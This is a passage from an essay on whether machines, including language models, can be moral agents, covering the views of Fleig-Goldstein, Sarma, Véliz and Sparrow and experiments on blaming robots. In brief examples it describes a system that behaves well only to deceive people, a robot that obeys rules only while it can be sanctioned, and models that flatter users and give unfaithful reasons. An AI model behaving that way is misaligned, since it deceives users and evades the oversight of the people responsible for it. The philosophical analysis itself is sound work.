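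A common objection is that the theory is too generous. It implies that a toaster that ordered bread when the bread box was empty would be committed to making toast. Fleig-Goldstein accepts this, because a weak commitment to toast doesn't make anything a responsible agent. A more troubling case is a system that recycles only to deceive people about its character. The theory implies that it does have a limited commitment to recycling, as part of a larger commitment to deceive. Similarly, a robot that cared only about avoiding sanctions could adapt very cleverly to keep the reading room quiet, and would stop doing so only when it believed that nobody could sanction it.

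The theory's great advantage is that people can test it on a real machine. But the tests can't establish its central philosophical claim, that an agent with strong enough commitments of this kind is a fitting target for blame. Someone who thinks an agent must also have feelings to be blamed could accept every result and still deny that the machine was accountable.

### The argument from optimisation

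Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that no amount of testing could reveal a moral agent in a system built on optimisation. A court recording and a witness can produce the same true sentence, but only the witness has a duty to tell the truth and can break it. According to Sarma, a language model is like the recording. The argument has four main premises:

1. An agent that norms govern must treat some boundaries as absolute, so that no gain elsewhere can buy a violation.
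2. It must also be able to stop when it comes up against such a boundary. The alarm must interrupt its reasoning directly. If the alarm were a further piece of reasoning, it could fail in the same way, and the agent would need another alarm to check it, and so on without end.
3. A system whose every step comes from maximising an objective can do neither. It puts all values on one scale, and it always continues with whichever option scores highest.
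4. Language models that learn from human ratings are systems of this kind.

Sarma concludes that these systems are instruments, that instruments differ in kind from agents, and that the people who design, deploy and operate these systems remain entirely responsible for what the systems do.

The danger described in the first and third premises is real. If accuracy is worth 100 points and pleasing the user is worth 10, a system that adds them up will sacrifice accuracy as soon as it can gain 101 points of user satisfaction. Sarma sees flattery by language models as an example. The library robot with a fixed weight of 5 on quiet had the same flaw, because it would break the rule for a shortcut worth 8 points.

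But the first premise is demanding. Most norms are not absolute, and a robot that would never break the silence, even to warn of a falling shelf, would be following the norm badly. Sarma could say that only some boundaries need to be absolute, so an agent might trade off quiet against helpfulness as long as it never sacrifices, for example, a reader's safety. Many ordinary people would fail even this condition if the incentive were strong enough. Sarma replies that they have the capacity to stop but don't use it.

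The third premise is too broad. Alcaraz's taxi first discards every action with more than the minimum number of expected violations, and only then compares rewards. Sarma objects that such rankings contain a hidden exchange rate between the goals, because the designer has to choose when the first goal is satisfied well enough to move on to the second. That is true of the tolerant version of the taxi, which accepts small differences in compliance. The strict version has no such threshold, and no amount of reward can compensate for one extra expected violation. Economists have known since the 1950s that no single numerical scale can represent a strict ranking of this kind when both quantities vary continuously. The strict taxi may still be a poor moral agent, but for some reason other than putting everything on one scale.

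It seems that engineers could also satisfy the second premise. A simple circuit could cut power to the robot's loudspeaker whenever the sound passed a limit, whatever the rest of the program was calculating. Sarma compares the required alarm to a watchdog timer, a device that resets a computer when its software hangs, but says that an agent's alarm must be part of the agent, whereas an added filter amounts to outside management. It isn't obvious why a circuit inside the robot's body would count as outside the agent. Sarma leaves open whether a system that combines optimisation with other components could qualify, so the argument doesn't rule out many of the designs with explicit rules and separate judges.

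The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Training adjusts a language model's weights to increase a reward, but the finished model usually runs with fixed weights and doesn't calculate that reward. It assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text and draws one. Sarma counts this as optimisation because the probabilities come from training that maximised reward.

If a history of optimisation were enough to rule out moral agency, it would rule out people too, because natural selection shaped their brains. Sarma answers that evolution produced mechanisms that follow their own internal logic and don't calculate fitness as they go. The front part of the brain, for instance, can override an impulse towards reward. That is a good defence of people, but a defender of language models can use it too, because training may have produced mechanisms that follow their own logic and don't calculate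 reward. Researchers would have to examine a particular network to find out whether any of its mechanisms can override the others, so Sarma is wrong to claim that the answer follows from the mathematics of optimisation.

Active inference, the theory behind the simulated car that detected a siren, treats the brain as constantly minimising free energy. If this is a complete account of the brain, Sarma's argument excludes people from moral agency too. Sarma says that almost any behaviour can be redescribed as optimisation, so describing the brain this way doesn't establish what it is. This seems right, but it weakens the case against machines being moral agents in the same way.

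Sarma also holds that outside observation can prove that the alarm is absent but never that it is present. Sarma's evidence for its absence is that models flatter users, invent facts and give reasons that didn't produce their conclusions. But people do all of these things too, and if they can do so while having a capacity to stop that they don't use, a machine's failures alone can't show that it lacks one.

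### The case for feeling

Sarma sets consciousness aside, and Fleig-Goldstein stays neutral about whether inner mental states are necessary. Other philosophers think this leaves out what matters most. In *Moral Zombies* (2021), Carissa Véliz compares algorithms to philosophical zombies, hypothetical beings that behave exactly as people do but experience nothing. Véliz argues that such a being couldn't be a moral agent because it wouldn't understand what it was doing. In Véliz's view, an agent must know what pain is like to know what it means to hurt someone. For an algorithm, values are only items on a list, perhaps with numbers attached. Véliz concludes that a being that feels nothing can't value anything, so it can't act for moral reasons.

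This argument applies to the library robot. Its store gives warnings a demand of 0.98, and the robot could explain that a falling shelf injures people. It might pass every test of competence in this section. On Véliz's view, it still wouldn't grasp why an injury is bad, just as a person blind from birth wouldn't know what red looks like from a table of wavelengths.

Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion in *Killer Robots* (2007) by arguing from the nature of punishment. Holding an agent responsible means accepting that it could deserve punishment, and an agent can be punished only if it can suffer. Shutting down a machine that feels nothing may protect people, but it doesn't punish the machine. The "punishments" in the simulations with berries and beams only lowered a number.

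Opponents can reply that moral understanding comes in several forms. People who are born unable to feel physical pain can learn that it is wrong to hurt others. But they do have other feelings, such as grief and fear, so the example shows only that an agent needn't have felt the particular harm. Psychopaths can recognise violations and seem to feel little about them, yet many legal systems hold them responsible. Those who think feeling is necessary may answer that those systems are wrong, or that psychopaths feel enough to value their own lives.

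Lazar asks whether a machine that judged well without feeling anything would be a counterexample to sentimentalism, the family of theories that base moral judgment on emotion. If researchers instead found that its judgments depended on internal states that worked like emotions, sentimentalists could take that as support. Neither result would show whether the machine felt anything. The argument that moral agency requires feeling therefore leaves machine moral agency possible, but makes it depend on machine consciousness, which nobody currently knows how to detect with confidence.

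### Blaming robots and people for the same choice

People make moral judgments about machines even though philosophers haven't settled whether machines are moral agents. In *Sacrifice One for the Good of Many?* (2015), Malle, Scheutz and colleagues reported two online experiments with 316 participants. Participants read about a repairman or an advanced repair robot that sees a runaway train carrying four miners towards their deaths and can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one miner. In the first experiment, 49% of those who read that the man diverted the train called this morally wrong, compared with 13% for the robot. People blamed the man more for diverting the train than for doing nothing, and they blamed the robot more than the man for doing nothing.

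A second study, *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Magar and Scheutz, 2019), used a military case in which a human pilot, an AI system or an autonomous drone has to decide whether to launch a missile at a terrorist compound when the strike might kill a child. Among participants who were willing to judge the machines, more than 80% said the agent should launch, whichever kind of agent it was. Participants blamed the human pilot clearly more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but this difference was smaller for the machines. The researchers suggest that people see a pilot as part of a chain of command, which justifies launching a strike that superiors have approved, and are less ready to see a machine that way.

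These experiments show that many people can use the language of blame for machines, and that they don't simply treat a machine as a human. The experiments are weak evidence that any machine deserves blame, because the participants read a short description of an imaginary robot and their answers couldn't depend on how a real one works. In the military study, 72% were comfortable making moral judgments about the AI system but only 51% about the drone, although both faced the same decision. The difference presumably came from what the words "AI" and "drone" brought to mind.

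Labels also affect how people judge moral reasoning. In *A moral Turing test*, participants read justifications written by a person or a language model and guessed which was which. They guessed correctly more often than chance, but less than 75% of the time. They were less likely to agree with a justification if they believed a machine had written it, whether or not they were right. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* used judgments of harmful acts and breaches of convention. Participants rated the model's answers as better than the human ones, by a larger margin for harmful acts. So knowing that a machine wrote a piece of moral reasoning could lead readers to discount it even if they would otherwise rate it highly.

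People can agree about who deserves blame and still be wrong. Communities have put animals on trial and have excused powerful people for obvious crimes. The experiments are still useful to a library because they help predict whom readers will be angry with when the robot makes a noise. Readers who direct all their anger at the robot may overlook the manager who sent it through the reading room at noon.
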